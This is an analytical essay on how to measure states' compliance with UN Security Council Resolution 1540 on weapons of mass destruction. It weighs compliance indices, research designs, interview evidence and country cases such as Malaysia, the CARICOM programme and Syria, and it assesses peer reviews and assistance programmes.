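| Ability to prevent financing of proliferation | 400 | 30% |

The gap between legislation and enforcement is the most useful part of this table, since the matrix has no comparable measure of enforcement. The enforcement scores depend partly on the judgement of the Institute's staff, who drew on their own studies of smuggling cases and on interviews covering more than 60 countries, and could add or subtract points.

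In the index, only 76 countries, or 38 per cent of the entities covered, had a comprehensive export-control law for both nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which have civilian as well as military uses. In the 2022 matrices, states had filled 51 per cent of the boxes for border and export controls. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with the low threshold for marking an X in the matrix.

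Between the 2021 and 2023 editions, the average total score rose from 546 to 579 points, with the largest gains in financing controls and international commitments, but Morocco was the only country to join the 76. The average can thus rise while the laws the resolution most plainly demands barely change. Even new laws may have little effect. Albright and colleagues could not identify the necessary licensing process in Thailand, Panama or Kenya, all of which had recently passed comprehensive laws.

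The index is only partly independent of the Committee's records. For several indicators, such as controls on goods in transit, the staff started from the Committee's matrices. They generally checked the entries against the laws and searched government websites when a matrix was blank. The index may still contain some errors from the matrices, but probably fewer than a score based on the matrices alone.

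The Institute answers the objection that rankings are unfair to small states by also comparing countries within three groups: 56 potential suppliers of sensitive goods, 58 countries of concern as transshipment points, and 86 others. Potential suppliers need two-thirds of the points to qualify as high scorers, and countries in the other two groups need half. In the 2023 edition, 36 potential suppliers, 25 transshipment countries and 6 of the others qualified.

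Using this index instead of NTI's would have changed Conroy's case studies. Malaysia ranks 40th with 882 points and South Africa 41st with 878, while Argentina falls outside the top 50. Malaysia and Argentina have changed places, and both now fit the idea that the rule of law predicts compliance. Some of the difference reflects the decade between the two indices, and some their subjects, since NTI concentrates on the security of nuclear materials and the Institute on trade. Still, a finding about which states complied may depend heavily on which index the researcher picked.

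### No country outside the rule

The Security Council bound all 191 UN members to Resolution 1540 on the same day, so researchers cannot look for its effect by comparing the laws passed in the following years by states that were bound and states that were not. Entities outside the UN, such as Taiwan, Kosovo and the Cook Islands, are too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

Conroy draws on a 1996 article by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued that states tend to join agreements they already intend to keep. High compliance with a voluntary treaty may therefore be weak evidence of the treaty's influence. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem because it applied to governments whether or not they agreed to it. For Conroy, the real test is the behavior of states that would never have joined a voluntary version. But nobody knows for certain which states those are,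 or what they would have done without the resolution.

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) examines why states develop export controls against proliferation. Comparing countries in this way can identify traits that separate governments with strong controls from those without, but it cannot detect the effect of pressure that the resolution put equally on every government. If the resolution had raised every country's score by ten points, the countries with good courts would still lead the others by the same margin.

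Comparing the years before and after 2004 would be more direct, but the major indices started too late. NTI first published its index in 2012, and the Institute followed in 2017. A researcher could reconstruct earlier years from the dates of the laws. But the resolution came between the exposure of Khan's network and a large expansion of the European Union, and any of the three could have caused a jump in new laws after April 2004.

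### Other reasons for new laws

Treaties are one rival explanation for why some states complied. Gibson and Shirazyan asked how many states apply their weapons laws to conduct abroad, which matters if a broker can escape a law by moving to a neighboring country. Of the 179 states whose matrices they examined, 51 reported having laws that apply abroad. Of these, 50 applied them to chemical weapons, 44 to biological weapons and 43 to nuclear weapons.

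The two researchers then read the legislation of 36 of these states more closely. All 36 could prosecute their own nationals for acts abroad, and most could also prosecute residents. In Switzerland, for example, a citizen or resident who helps to make or broker such weapons abroad can face up to ten years in prison, whatever the law of the other country. Nearly half could also prosecute some foreigners for acts abroad, if the acts threatened the state's own interests or were among the gravest international crimes.

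Slightly more states reported such laws for chemical weapons than for nuclear or biological weapons. This fits the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals abroad. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons contain no such requirement, so some of the laws that count towards Resolution 1540 may exist because of the Convention. But nearly every state had joined the Convention by then, and only 50 of 179 reported a chemical weapons law that covered their nationals abroad. Unless the matrices missed a great many laws, most governments had not passed such a law despite an explicit treaty duty to do so.

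Accession to the European Union is probably the strongest rival explanation for compliance in one group of countries. Ten states joined on 1 May 2004, three days after the Council adopted the resolution, and EU members apply a common regulation on dual-use exports. All 27 current members, including these ten, are in the top 50 of the Peddling Peril Index. Latvia, which ranks sixth, had also joined NATO in March 2004. No regression can separate the resolution's effect on Latvia's export controls from the effects of joining the EU and NATO.

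American pressure is harder to observe. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* describes two ways US sanctions on one country can change behaviour in others. Political leaders enforce export controls so as not to appear to undermine Washington, and firms avoid sales that have become riskier and more expensive.

Threats of sanctions can also work without showing up in the data. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have not stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that selection effects have hidden their success. A government that gives in before it is punished never appears in a list of sanctioned states. Similarly, a government might pass an export-control law to forestall American complaints, and a dataset of sanctions would not record it. But Kaplow's *Membership*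 (2022) found that American pressure does not explain changes in nonproliferation treaty membership over time well, and stressed the importance of how effective states believed the regime to be. Pressure may be an equally incomplete explanation for domestic laws.

Commercial interests can encourage or discourage compliance. Export controls delay exporters and reduce their sales, but foreign suppliers may refuse to ship advanced equipment to a country that lacks them. Albright and colleagues advise suppliers to be extremely cautious with the lowest-scoring countries, and in some cases to avoid trading with them. Conroy suspected a commercial motive in both Argentina and South Africa.

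### Using the dates of expert visits

The Committee's experts visited different countries in different years, so researchers can study the effect of the visits by comparing countries that had been visited with those that had not. They have no such comparison group for the resolution itself, which took effect everywhere at once.

Suppose that the experts visited ten countries in 2012 and another ten in 2018. Each group passed five relevant laws from 2007 to 2011. From 2013 to 2017, the first group passed twelve and the second, not yet visited, passed eight. The second group's increase of three suggests that the first group would have passed about three of its seven extra laws without the visits, so the estimated effect of the visits is four laws. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

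The method assumes that visited and unvisited states would have followed the same trend without the visits, which is doubtful because the experts come only by invitation. A ministry that is already drafting a law may invite them to help finish it. Researchers could check for this by looking at the years just before each visit. If the visited states were already passing more laws in 2010 and 2011, the visits probably followed the reforms.

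Researchers could also compare governments with a similar prior commitment to nonproliferation. They might use Kaplow's (2015) measure of states' nonproliferation preferences, which is based on the agreements each state had joined.

Researchers should date each law by the year it was adopted, so that an old statute the experts found during a visit does not count as a result of the visit. They should also compare newly visited countries only with countries the experts had not yet visited, because countries visited earlier may still be responding to those visits.

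Comparing how quickly the same government legislated on different subjects could give a better estimate of the resolution's effect. The resolution added much more on biological weapons and the brokering of sensitive goods than on chemical weapons, where the Convention already bound most states. If it mattered, a government should have legislated faster after 2004 on the first two subjects than on chemical weapons. Disease outbreaks would complicate the comparison for biological weapons, and some governments may have left these subjects until last because they were difficult, so a slow response would not prove that the resolution had no effect.

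All of these designs count laws. The matrix has no yearly figures on enforcement, so researchers who wanted to measure it would have to collect those figures from each government for the periods before and after each visit.

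## What interviews and country histories show about changes inside governments

A count of laws shows whether each government legislated, but not whether a customs chief started talking to the health ministry or why a cabinet passed a bill it had left alone for five years. To learn that, researchers have to interview the people involved or reconstruct events country by country. This evidence is more detailed than the statistics, but it comes from a small number of witnesses, many of whom worked for the Committee or on programmes that carry out the resolution.

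### Shirazyan's interviews

Sarah Shirazyan, a Stanford legal scholar, wanted to know why governments had not ignored Resolution 1540, which many of them thought the Security Council had no right to pass. Her doctoral thesis, *Combating proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2017), draws on 48 in-depth interviews, fieldwork, documents and administrative data. Her later journal article, *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, draws on 52 interviews.

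Shirazyan had worked at the UN's disarmament office, which provides the Committee's staff support. This probably helped her reach officials, but it also affected whose views she heard. Her article on regional organisations, *'Synergies of Strengths'* (2018), cites interviews only with a Committee expert and senior UN officials, all held in New York in 2013 and 2014. People in those posts know how the Committee reached its decisions and what diplomats told it, but they are less likely to know whether customs officers in a distant port open containers.

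### The dispute over the Council as legislator

Shirazyan begins her account in 2004, when she says many governments rejected rules prescribed by outsiders, accused the Council of acting as a global legislator, and refused to commit resources.

*Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007) sets out the legal objection to Resolution 1540. Under Article 26 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may draw up plans for regulating weapons but must submit them to the UN's members. Article 11 gives the General Assembly a say in the principles of disarmament. On this view, the Council used its Chapter VII powers, which exist for emergencies, to do alone what the Charter requires it to do with others. The Chatham House briefing by Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst supports part of this argument, noting that apart from Resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council had used Chapter VII only for particular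 situations or particular conduct.

The Council's defenders can reply that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one country. A smuggling network that spans several countries is hard to address one state at a time. The legal question remains open, but governments have largely stopped pressing it.

The political objections were at least as strong. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, recounts that the American draft circulated for months from December 2003 among the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, before the ten elected members saw it. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, complained that the text required much of them on non-proliferation and little of the nuclear powers on disarmament. Some also saw it as a way for rich countries to keep denying them technology, according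 to Shirazyan's conference slides, *A Paper Tiger or a World Free of Nuclear Terrorism?* The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Terrorism and UN Security Council Resolution 1540* names Brazil among the dissatisfied countries.

Yet supporters most value the feature that critics disliked, a universal, legally binding standard. Ten years on, the Arms Control Association (2014) considered the resolution's main accomplishment to be replacing a patchwork of commitments with such a standard.

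### How the Committee won governments over

According to Shirazyan's thesis, the Committee overcame this hostility by leading governments to see cooperation and flexibility as normal under the resolution, and by making participation less of a burden, since it asked for little and offered help. Although the UN's budget grouped the Committee with the bodies that oversee sanctions, the Committee held dialogues rather than investigations and ran workshops to explain the resolution. UN disarmament staff supported about 18 workshops between 2006 and 2013, with more than 150 countries taking part, and used them partly to assure governments that the Committee would not intrude.

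At the time of the Committee's first comprehensive review, its chair, the Costa Rican ambassador Jorge Urbina, said that issues of legitimacy "no longer existed". Shirazyan writes that the countries with the greatest concerns in 2004 had become the resolution's strongest proponents.

She then argues that the voluntary style that reassured governments also limited the Committee's ability to guide and support what they did at home. Because the Committee works by consensus, its experts could not analyse reports critically, assess threats or draw up profiles of particular countries. She considers the number of reports a "false metric" of success.

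### Did restraint produce the acceptance?

Shirazyan may somewhat overstate how poorly governments first received the resolution. The Security Council adopted it unanimously, and 129 states had reported within two years, before the Committee had held most of its workshops. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, judged in 2005 that the resolution had been "generally well received", because most governments regarded terrorists with weapons of mass destruction as a serious and urgent problem. Some of the acceptance that Shirazyan credits to the Committee's style may therefore have existed from the start.

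The objectors' later conduct does fit her account. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, uses a database of implementation in all UN member states from 2006 to 2015. In its regressions, membership of the Non-Aligned Movement is associated with more implementation over time. If these countries had kept resisting, the association should have been negative. The positive association could also reflect their low starting point, since low-scoring states generally rose fastest.

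Regional organisations provide better evidence, because some of them came to support the resolution after the workshops. Shirazyan reports that they were suspicious of it immediately after its adoption and reluctant to carry it out. Some argued that a Chapter VII measure was the Council's own responsibility. After the workshops, the African Union, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted decisions or programmes in support of it. Other regional bodies still do not treat it as a priority. The reassurance probably helped, though there is no similar group that the UN did not reassure to compare these organisations with.

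### Did restraint limit the results?

Results have fallen short of the Council's goal of full implementation by 2021, which it set at a meeting in May 2014 (UN Security Council, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, 2014). In the Committee's 2022 review, states had filled little more than half of their boxes. But restraint is only one possible cause. The Committee was also badly short of experts, many governments were poor, and the obligations were vague, as Shirazyan herself mentions.

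The case for blaming restraint is strongest where the problem was the information in the reports. A committee with permission to question reports could have asked a government why it cited a law unrelated to weapons, or why it denied something that other members of the Committee believed to be true. Sending such a letter would have required some political nerve but very little money.

The case for public grading is weaker for enforcement in poor countries, because a small island state would still have had the same few customs officers after being graded. But the George Mason dissertation suggests that money and staff are only part of the explanation. It finds that implementation is associated with economic capacity and foreign aid, which help a willing government, and with political will and security interests, which affect whether a government is willing. It recommends "naming and praising",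 "naming and shaming", and withholding promised benefits until a state does better. The Committee's offers of help do not address cases where a government has the means to comply but chooses not to.

Shirazyan's trade-off is therefore plausible but only partly demonstrated, because there has been only one 1540 Committee and researchers cannot learn from interviews how many governments would have reported to a stricter one.

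### Are early choices hard to reverse?

Shirazyan also argues that the Committee's early choices were path-dependent, meaning that once it had adopted a way of working, changing course became harder. *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (Weiner, Braun and colleagues, 2007), a report by four Stanford researchers, proposed reforms ten years before her study. Comparing those reforms with what happened next allows a rough test of her argument. The two works are not wholly independent, because Allen Weiner later co-supervised Shirazyan's thesis.

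| Proposal in 2007 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A longer or indefinite mandate | Ten years in 2011, and ten more in 2022 |
| More money and a long-term professional staff | One more expert post, from eight to nine, in 2012 |
| Specific advice to each state on its laws | Help for states that ask; a general and voluntary guide to export controls in 2026 |
| Information from companies, private groups and individuals | Matrices still use national reports and other official government information |
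| Assessment of how states apply their laws | Matrices still disclaim any judgement on the degree of compliance |

The Council readily extended the Committee's mandate, but the Committee has not taken on judging governments. Shirazyan's argument predicts this pattern. Governments had cooperated on the understanding that nobody would judge them, and the Committee would break that understanding if it started to judge them.

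A simpler explanation fits the table equally well. One opponent, such as Russia, can block a judging role. If the same governments hold the same objections as in 2004, the rules would stay as they are even if early choices had no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to find members who once wanted restraint and no longer do, but still think abandoning it would cause too many problems. Urbina's statement that the legitimacy problem was over hints at this, since the restraint outlasted the problem it was meant to solve. But the interviews that Shirazyan cites predate the reviews of 2016 and 2022, when members had the best opportunities to change course.

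According to Richard Cupitt's article for the Arms Control Association, the Committee at first filled in the matrices using only what states reported to it. When it became clear that almost all states had left out many of their relevant laws, the Committee agreed to let its experts consult other official sources. Members could easily accept this change because it raised most countries' totals.

### Ministries that had to meet

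According to Cupitt, the non-binding request for reports also changed how some governments worked, an effect that no matrix records. To write a solid report, a foreign ministry needed answers from customs, health, police and nuclear regulators. In his account, this created pressure for new interagency bodies, which often connected these authorities for the first time. Reporting on Resolution 1540 became part of some officials' job descriptions. Once the officials had met, they could also tell one another what they planned to do.

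He was in a good position to observe this, since he spent seven years reading the reports and talking to the officials who wrote them. He also had an interest in believing that the work mattered, though he sharply criticised the Committee's standards and staffing. However, he gives no figures. When members of the Committee once asked how many states had set up interagency bodies for the resolution, nobody could tell them, because the Committee would have had to decide months or years earlier to collect that information.

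The number of national points of contact is a rough measure of change inside governments. By 2019, 116 states had named one, according to the 1540 Committee (2019), and some of these officials also coordinated their government's work on the resolution. But a point of contact could represent a working committee of eight ministries or be one diplomat who forwards emails. Cupitt reports anecdotes of national coordinators consulting their counterparts abroad, but says such coordinators were few.

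Cupitt's evidence is stronger for international organisations, because their decisions are public. Many passed resolutions calling on their members to implement Resolution 1540. Several built it into their work programmes, some wrote new guidance or protocols to match its obligations, and the OSCE, CARICOM and the Central American Integration System appointed coordinators. In December 2010, 27 organisations met in Vienna to compare their work on the resolution. Organisations usually asked the Committee's experts for advice before they acted, so the resolution probably caused at least some of these changes. Cupitt finds it unclear whether the resolution led states to cooperate more with one another outside these organisations.

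Experts who work for UN sanctions and counter-terrorism committees also used the Committee's matrices as a starting point for understanding a country's border controls, and some national officials used them to plan reforms.

### Malaysia and the timing of its law

Malaysia's trade ministry says the country passed the Strategic Trade Act because Resolution 1540 required it. That explains well why the cabinet decided to start drafting in 2005, a year after Malaysia first reported to the Committee. It does not explain why the law took until 2010, since the obligation did not change in those years.

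The resolution also does not explain the differences between neighbours. Singapore's law on strategic goods took effect in January 2003, more than a year before the Council adopted the resolution, while five other ASEAN members still had no comprehensive law by 2026. In this region, the resolution was neither necessary nor sufficient for such a law.

The additional pressure most likely came from the American government. In February 2004, two months before the Council acted, it was already urging Malaysia to tighten its controls. Malaysia had reason to hesitate, because it saw little danger to its own security and its ports and electronics exporters could lose business if permits slowed them down. Malaysia's incentives changed after Najib Razak became prime minister in April 2009 and sought closer relations with the United States. In April 2010 President Obama held the first Nuclear Security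 Summit in Washington and congratulated Najib on Malaysia's stance on weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia published the Act in its official gazette two months later.

A new leader and the prospect of political and economic rewards from the United States therefore explain the timing better than the resolution does. The resolution may still have mattered indirectly. It gave the trade ministry a legal reason to start drafting, and let Najib present the law as a duty to the UN rather than a favour to Washington. Malaysia also included the resolution's controls on transit and transshipment in the Act. Interviews are useful for weighing motives like these, but officials would rather say that their country was meeting an international obligation than that it was giving in to American pressure.

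The clearest recent sign of enforcement is the July 2025 permit requirement for American AI chips, which shows that officials are using the Act. It is unknown whether the Act has kept anything from a buyer like Khan's customers, and his own case provides no evidence because the Act came years later.

### The Caribbean coordinator

Malaysia had a large trade ministry and a powerful partner that wanted something from it. Most CARICOM countries had little strategic industry and few officials to spare. Stabroek News' *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation* (2011) reports that they had looked for ways to comply from the beginning, but lacked legal, regulatory and administrative capacity. In June 2008 their ambassadors at the UN recommended implementing the resolution together.

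The regional programme formally began in January 2010, according to CARICOM, under O'Neil Hamilton, a Jamaican diplomat who had worked on security for the Cricket World Cup in Jamaica. Hamilton's team first compared each country's laws with the resolution and looked at which agencies had the power to enforce them. Many countries had no system of strategic trade controls. The team then drafted a model legal framework that governments could use to amend their laws. CARICOM reports that in July 2010 the programme held the first training in the Caribbean on recognising sensitive goods, together with an agency of the US Department of Energy and the University of the West Indies. The Department of Energy also helped to pay for the programme.

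Shirazyan calls this a success story and concludes that such programmes need political support from the region, a dedicated coordinator, steady funding, and benefits for both sides. Caribbean governments worry far more about hurricanes and drug smuggling than about nuclear smuggling. The programme appealed to them because an emergency team or a trained customs officer could help with all three.

Of the three country histories, this is the strongest evidence that the resolution changed something inside governments. The programme existed to carry out the resolution, and a region with so little sensitive industry would probably not have surveyed its strategic trade laws otherwise. But Shirazyan's broader claim, that implementation works best where regional institutions are most active, rests on one interview with an unnamed UN official whose organisation was promoting the regional approach.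 Regional bodies may also be most active where governments are already willing to implement the resolution.

Hamilton was less enthusiastic in a later presentation to Caribbean parliamentarians. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (Hamilton, 2019) still listed effective national contact offices and an administrative structure to coordinate legal and enforcement work as basic needs for the main weapons treaties. Nine years after the programme began, the training and the model law had not removed the shortage of institutions.

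Hamilton gave his most candid account in *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation* (2024), a letter to a journal about the resolution. By then he had also coordinated a UN programme on the resolution in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. He describes motivated officials who also have to report under several treaties, in governments that understandably spend first on food, health and schools. He writes that the work has often become "a largely performative exercise", with firm statements of support but no policies to carry them out. Recorded implementation rose in some countries over the previous decade, but he does not think its quality improved enough to reduce the risks measurably. More frequent reports had not necessarily led to matrices with strong evidence of legislation or regulation.

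Hamilton points to staff turnover as a cause. If the one official who understands export licensing leaves, the ministry loses the skills that a donor paid to develop and the contacts needed to ask for more help. This limits the effect that Cupitt observed. An interagency meeting in 2005 may have brought officials together for the first time, but it does little good in 2015 if they have all moved on. Hamilton sees more promise in permanent national authorities, such as Jamaica's regulator for hazardous substances, because licensing and inspections are part of their daily work.

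His criticism carries weight because he spent much of his career on these programmes and had an interest in praising them. But he writes about the developing world in general and gives no figures, so his letter cannot show how far any one Caribbean country has progressed. It is most informative about the step from passing laws to enforcing them, where the Committee's records are weakest.

### Syria's denial

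For Syria, the documents reveal more than any interview. Its government first reported in October 2004 and sent three additions in 2005 and another on 29 May 2013. *Towards Improving the United Nations Nonproliferation Mandate*, a post from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Syria denied having chemical weapons in its report. American officials did not believe it. NTI's chronology of the Syrian programme records that in January 2007 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told a Senate committee that Syria had had a chemical weapons programme for many years. The United States sat on the 1540 Committee throughout, but the committee's matrix had no place to record its doubts.

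In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed large numbers of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared a stockpile. Inter Press Service's *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014) quotes the UN deputy secretary-general as saying that more than 90 per cent of the declared weapons had left the country by May 2014.

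The Committee's file on Syria barely reflected this, although the experts had followed their rules. The matrix that the 1540 Committee (2015) revised in March 2015 still has an X beside Syria's statement that it "neither possesses nor intends to acquire" such weapons, and the same form gives the date Syria joined the Convention. A few pages later, the box for a law against using chemical weapons also has an X, because Syria's penal code covers toxic substances in its definition of terrorism.

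The next version, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved that December, no longer contains the statement. It probably disappeared because the new form drops the whole row, not because anyone corrected it. The 2020 matrix also has question marks for several bans on chemical and biological weapons where the earlier one had blanks. These entries are based on a 2001 arms act, which had been in force for 14 years when the experts revised the earlier matrix. By contrast, nine consecutive rows on export controls, from licensing to re-export, are empty for all three types of weapon.

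Syria is an imperfect test of the resolution, however. The bans in Resolution 1540 concern non-state actors, so a government could keep chemical weapons in 2004 without breaking the resolution, as long as it gave no help to such groups. Syria had also not yet joined the treaty that would have prohibited its stockpile. The case is therefore little evidence of whether the resolution stops terrorists. But Syria still had to account for and secure related materials, including its own. It could hardly report on how it guarded weapons it denied having, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war in which armed groups were seizing military bases.

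Syria is a much better test of self-reporting. It complied at the first level by reporting five times, and at the second it could cite some real laws. Neither the reports nor the laws gave other governments reliable information about its weapons stockpile. Interviews would not have helped either, because a Syrian diplomat in 2005 would presumably have repeated the official denial. A threat of force, followed by a treaty with inspectors, led to the removal of the declared weapons.

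Even inspectors struggled to get a complete declaration from Syria. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government amended its first declaration 20 times without meeting the verification standards of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors could at least establish that the declaration was incomplete, and they kept the question open until Assad's government fell in December 2024.

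## What peer reviews and assistance programmes achieved

The inspectors who kept questioning Syria's declaration had a treaty mandate to do so. The 1540 Committee relies on milder ways of bringing outsiders into a country's customs halls and laboratories, chiefly voluntary peer reviews and matching requests for assistance with providers. Because the matrix contains almost no information on enforcement, these two tools are the most likely place to find any effect the Committee has had on enforcement.

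### How a peer review runs

France proposed peer review in 2011 to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors. UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the UN crime research institute's journal on Resolution 1540, describes how governments have used the method under the resolution. The account is by Emiliano Buis and Marcelo Martínez of the Organization of American States (OAS), which has organised more of these reviews than anyone else. The participating governments decide what to cover and how, as there is no set model. They generally compare their laws and action plans, visit a customs post or a biological laboratory, and write a joint report, which they usually send to the Committee.

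The governments of the Philippines and Singapore published an unusually full record of their review of export controls, *UNSCR 1540 (2004) Peer Review Exercise on Export Controls* (2024). They first agreed to cover four subjects: laws and control lists, the adequacy of enforcement, controls on new dual-use technologies, and how each country applies Security Council resolutions at home. Japan paid for the exercise and sent an observer.

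On 28 and 29 May 2024, twelve Philippine officials from five agencies, including customs, the coast guard and the justice department, met three officials from Singapore in Manila. They explained their systems to each other and worked through hypothetical cases, including an exercise on gathering evidence that a court would accept. The same agencies met again in Singapore in early September to discuss the four subjects further and draft a joint document. Their UN missions sent it to the 1540 Committee's chair in December, and the Committee published it on 7 January 2025.

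The document contains useful information about the law but almost none about how it is applied in practice. It sets the two systems side by side and notes, for example, that breaching a permit condition in Singapore can bring a fine of S$50,000 and a year in prison. The governments had agreed to assess whether enforcement was adequate, but they gave no figures for refused permits, seizures or trials. They list the prosecution of offenders as an effective practice but mention no actual prosecutions.

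Neither government recorded a shortcoming in the other. They described Singapore's "catch-all" clause, which covers unlisted goods likely to end up in a weapons programme, but did not say whether the Philippines has one. Their joint recommendations are not addressed to anyone in particular. The first is to establish a clear legal framework for export controls, which Singapore had done in 2003 and the Philippines in 2015.

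The officials may well have been franker in the meeting room than in the reports. A customs officer who spends two days with a foreign colleague can ask how often the scanner breaks down, and neither has any reason to publish the answer. Participants may therefore learn more from the reviews than appears in the reports, but outsiders cannot check this.

### The reviews held so far

Governments have held at least nine such exercises. The last of them, in Pretoria, was officially a "peer-to-peer assistance exercise".

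| States | Date | What followed, or was already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia, Poland | 2013 | Croatia already had a strategy and a national commission |
| Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 2014 to 2017 | Second action plan from Kyrgyzstan in 2017 |
| Chile, Colombia | 2017 | Joint report; Chile still had no full legal framework for trade controls in late 2024 |
| Paraguay, Uruguay | 2019 | Organisers name no law |
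| Dominican Republic, Panama | 2019, follow-up in 2022 | Panama had a comprehensive trade control law by the 2023 edition of the Peddling Peril Index |
| Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 2023 | Organisers name no law |
| Ecuador, Paraguay | by 2024 | Ecuador's action plan, published in January 2025 |
| Philippines, Singapore | 2024 | Both already had laws |
| Botswana, South Africa | November 2025 | List of what Botswana still needs |

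None of the nine peer reviews clearly led to a new law. In some cases the reforms came first. The Croatian government adopted its strategy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction on 10 January 2013, and its Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs hosted the first meeting of the resulting commission on 15 March. Croatia's peer review with Poland, usually dated to 2013, came after that.

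Kyrgyzstan is a better candidate for a state that peer review prompted to act, because it sent the Committee a revised second action plan in 2017, the year it met Belarus and Tajikistan in Dushanbe for their three-way review. But according to the Committee chair's account of that year, Uzbekistan also submitted a second plan, and it had no part in the review. Something else was evidently prompting Central Asian governments to revise their plans, perhaps the regional workshops.

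Another possible explanation for Ecuador's plan is that an Ecuadorian ambassador chaired the Committee in 2024, which gave the government good reason to have a plan of its own.

Chile and Colombia sent the Committee nine pages of findings from their review with a *Note verbale dated 26 February 2018* (2018). Chile then took part in a second review, with Brazil and Mexico. Yet in December 2024 the officials who run the American and European assistance programmes still placed Chile among the countries making progress towards a legal framework for trade controls. After seven years and two reviews, Chile did not yet have such a framework, although the reviews may have helped it prepare one.

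Panama passed a law, but it had no identifiable licensing process, and in 2024 American, European and OAS advisers were still helping the country build and refine its system. The review with the Dominican Republic may have encouraged the legislation, or Panama may already have been preparing it when the review took place.

Buis and Martínez nevertheless consider peer review one of the most effective ways to share good practice, and call its success in Latin America very significant. They cite the contacts that officials keep up afterwards and the needs that the reviews identified, such as specialised staff and better risk analysis for exports. These are reasonable benefits, since a Paraguayan regulator who can phone a counterpart in Montevideo may resolve a doubtful shipment faster. But identifying needs is only the start of reform, and neither author names a law or procedure that a government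 adopted because of a review.

### Botswana and South Africa

The exchange between Botswana and South Africa in Pretoria from 4 to 6 November 2025 was more like training than a mutual review. UNODA's *Botswana and South Africa Deepen Cooperation on Resolution 1540* describes panels on licensing, control lists, proliferation financing and policing, with 29 officials from the two countries. Botswana's delegation also toured Protechnik, a South African laboratory that works on defence against chemical and biological weapons. South Korea and the European Union funded the exchange, which was the first of its kind that UNODA had supported in Africa.

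Botswana had by then been seeking help for four years, having submitted a request for assistance in 2021. The Committee's chair, Alfaro de Alba (2025), said in *Opening Statement at the Peer-to-Peer Assistance Exercise* that Japan, South Africa and several international organisations had responded with offers, and that various activities had followed. Botswana adopted an action plan in 2022, and in 2023 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) held workshops for Botswana and Zambia. UNODC (2023) credits this work with "a holistic approach to border security", but does not name a rule that changed. At another workshop on border and export controls, an official valued the shared understanding it gave the agencies involved, Sennam reported for Botswana's press agency.

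In November 2025, the two governments still listed export control regulations and a national control list among Botswana's needs. Without a list, customs officers have no settled way to decide which pumps or chemicals need a permit. Botswana does have a permanent authority for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the kind of institution that Hamilton thinks lasts longer than a trained individual. If that authority issues the regulations in the next year or two, the Pretoria exchange will deserve some of the credit, but it would be hard to say how much because Botswana had made stronger border and export controls a target in its plan three years earlier.

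### Who volunteers

Eighteen states, about 9 per cent of UN members, have taken part in the nine exercises, and Chile and Paraguay did so twice. Syria has not taken part. A government that hides a weapons programme has no reason to invite a neighbour's experts, and the Committee cannot make it do so. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, evaluates its members' defences against money laundering as a condition of membership. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* adds that peer reviews are less frequent under the resolution than in narrower fields such as nuclear security.

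Peer reviews depend on organisers and money as well as willing governments. Half of the eighteen states are in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the OAS has employed a full-time coordinator for the resolution since 2017. The European Union funded the most recent Latin American reviews through a project on biological security, and the organisers combined them with exercises for the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries elsewhere may be just as willing but have nobody to arrange a review.

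As with expert visits, selection makes the results hard to interpret, because it can make peer review look either more or less effective than it is. Singapore had little left to legislate in 2024, so the absence of a new law there is not evidence against peer review. Botswana wanted new regulations before it went to Pretoria, so their adoption would be weak evidence that peer review works. Governments with poor controls and no plans to change them would be the most informative cases, but they are the least likely to volunteer.

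### One request, from Dushanbe to the border

Paragraph 7 of the resolution recognises that some states lack "the legal and regulatory infrastructure, implementation experience and/or resources" to comply, and invites others to help them. A government seeking help sets out its needs in a request, for which the Committee offers a voluntary template, last revised in January 2025. The Committee publishes the request and passes it to states and organisations that offer assistance. It passes any offers back to the government, which then works out the details with the provider, but it does not pay for the help.

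Tajikistan is a fairly successful example. In 2021 its authorities reported that they had seized 133 pieces of uranium dioxide from citizens who allegedly meant to sell them at home or in Afghanistan. The pieces weighed 607 grams in total, far too little for a weapon. The country was also reopening five crossings on its Afghan border, where its guards needed equipment to detect radioactive material.

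The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, one of the registered providers, describes its response in UNICRI's journal. It received Tajikistan's request through the Committee in August 2022. After a year of exchanges, Tajikistan made a second formal request in August 2023, to a fund that the office runs with EU money. A team visited Dushanbe that October to settle what was needed. In October 2024 the office delivered 30 personal radiation detectors for the border troops and a four-wheel-drive vehicle for the agency that follows up suspicious readings. It also gave 28 guards two days of training in using, maintaining and storing the detectors.

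That took 26 months. If all thirty detectors went to the reopened crossings, each crossing would have received six, a modest number but useful to guards who had to watch for this kind of material. This is one of the few cases in the Committee's history in which a written request led to border guards receiving equipment.

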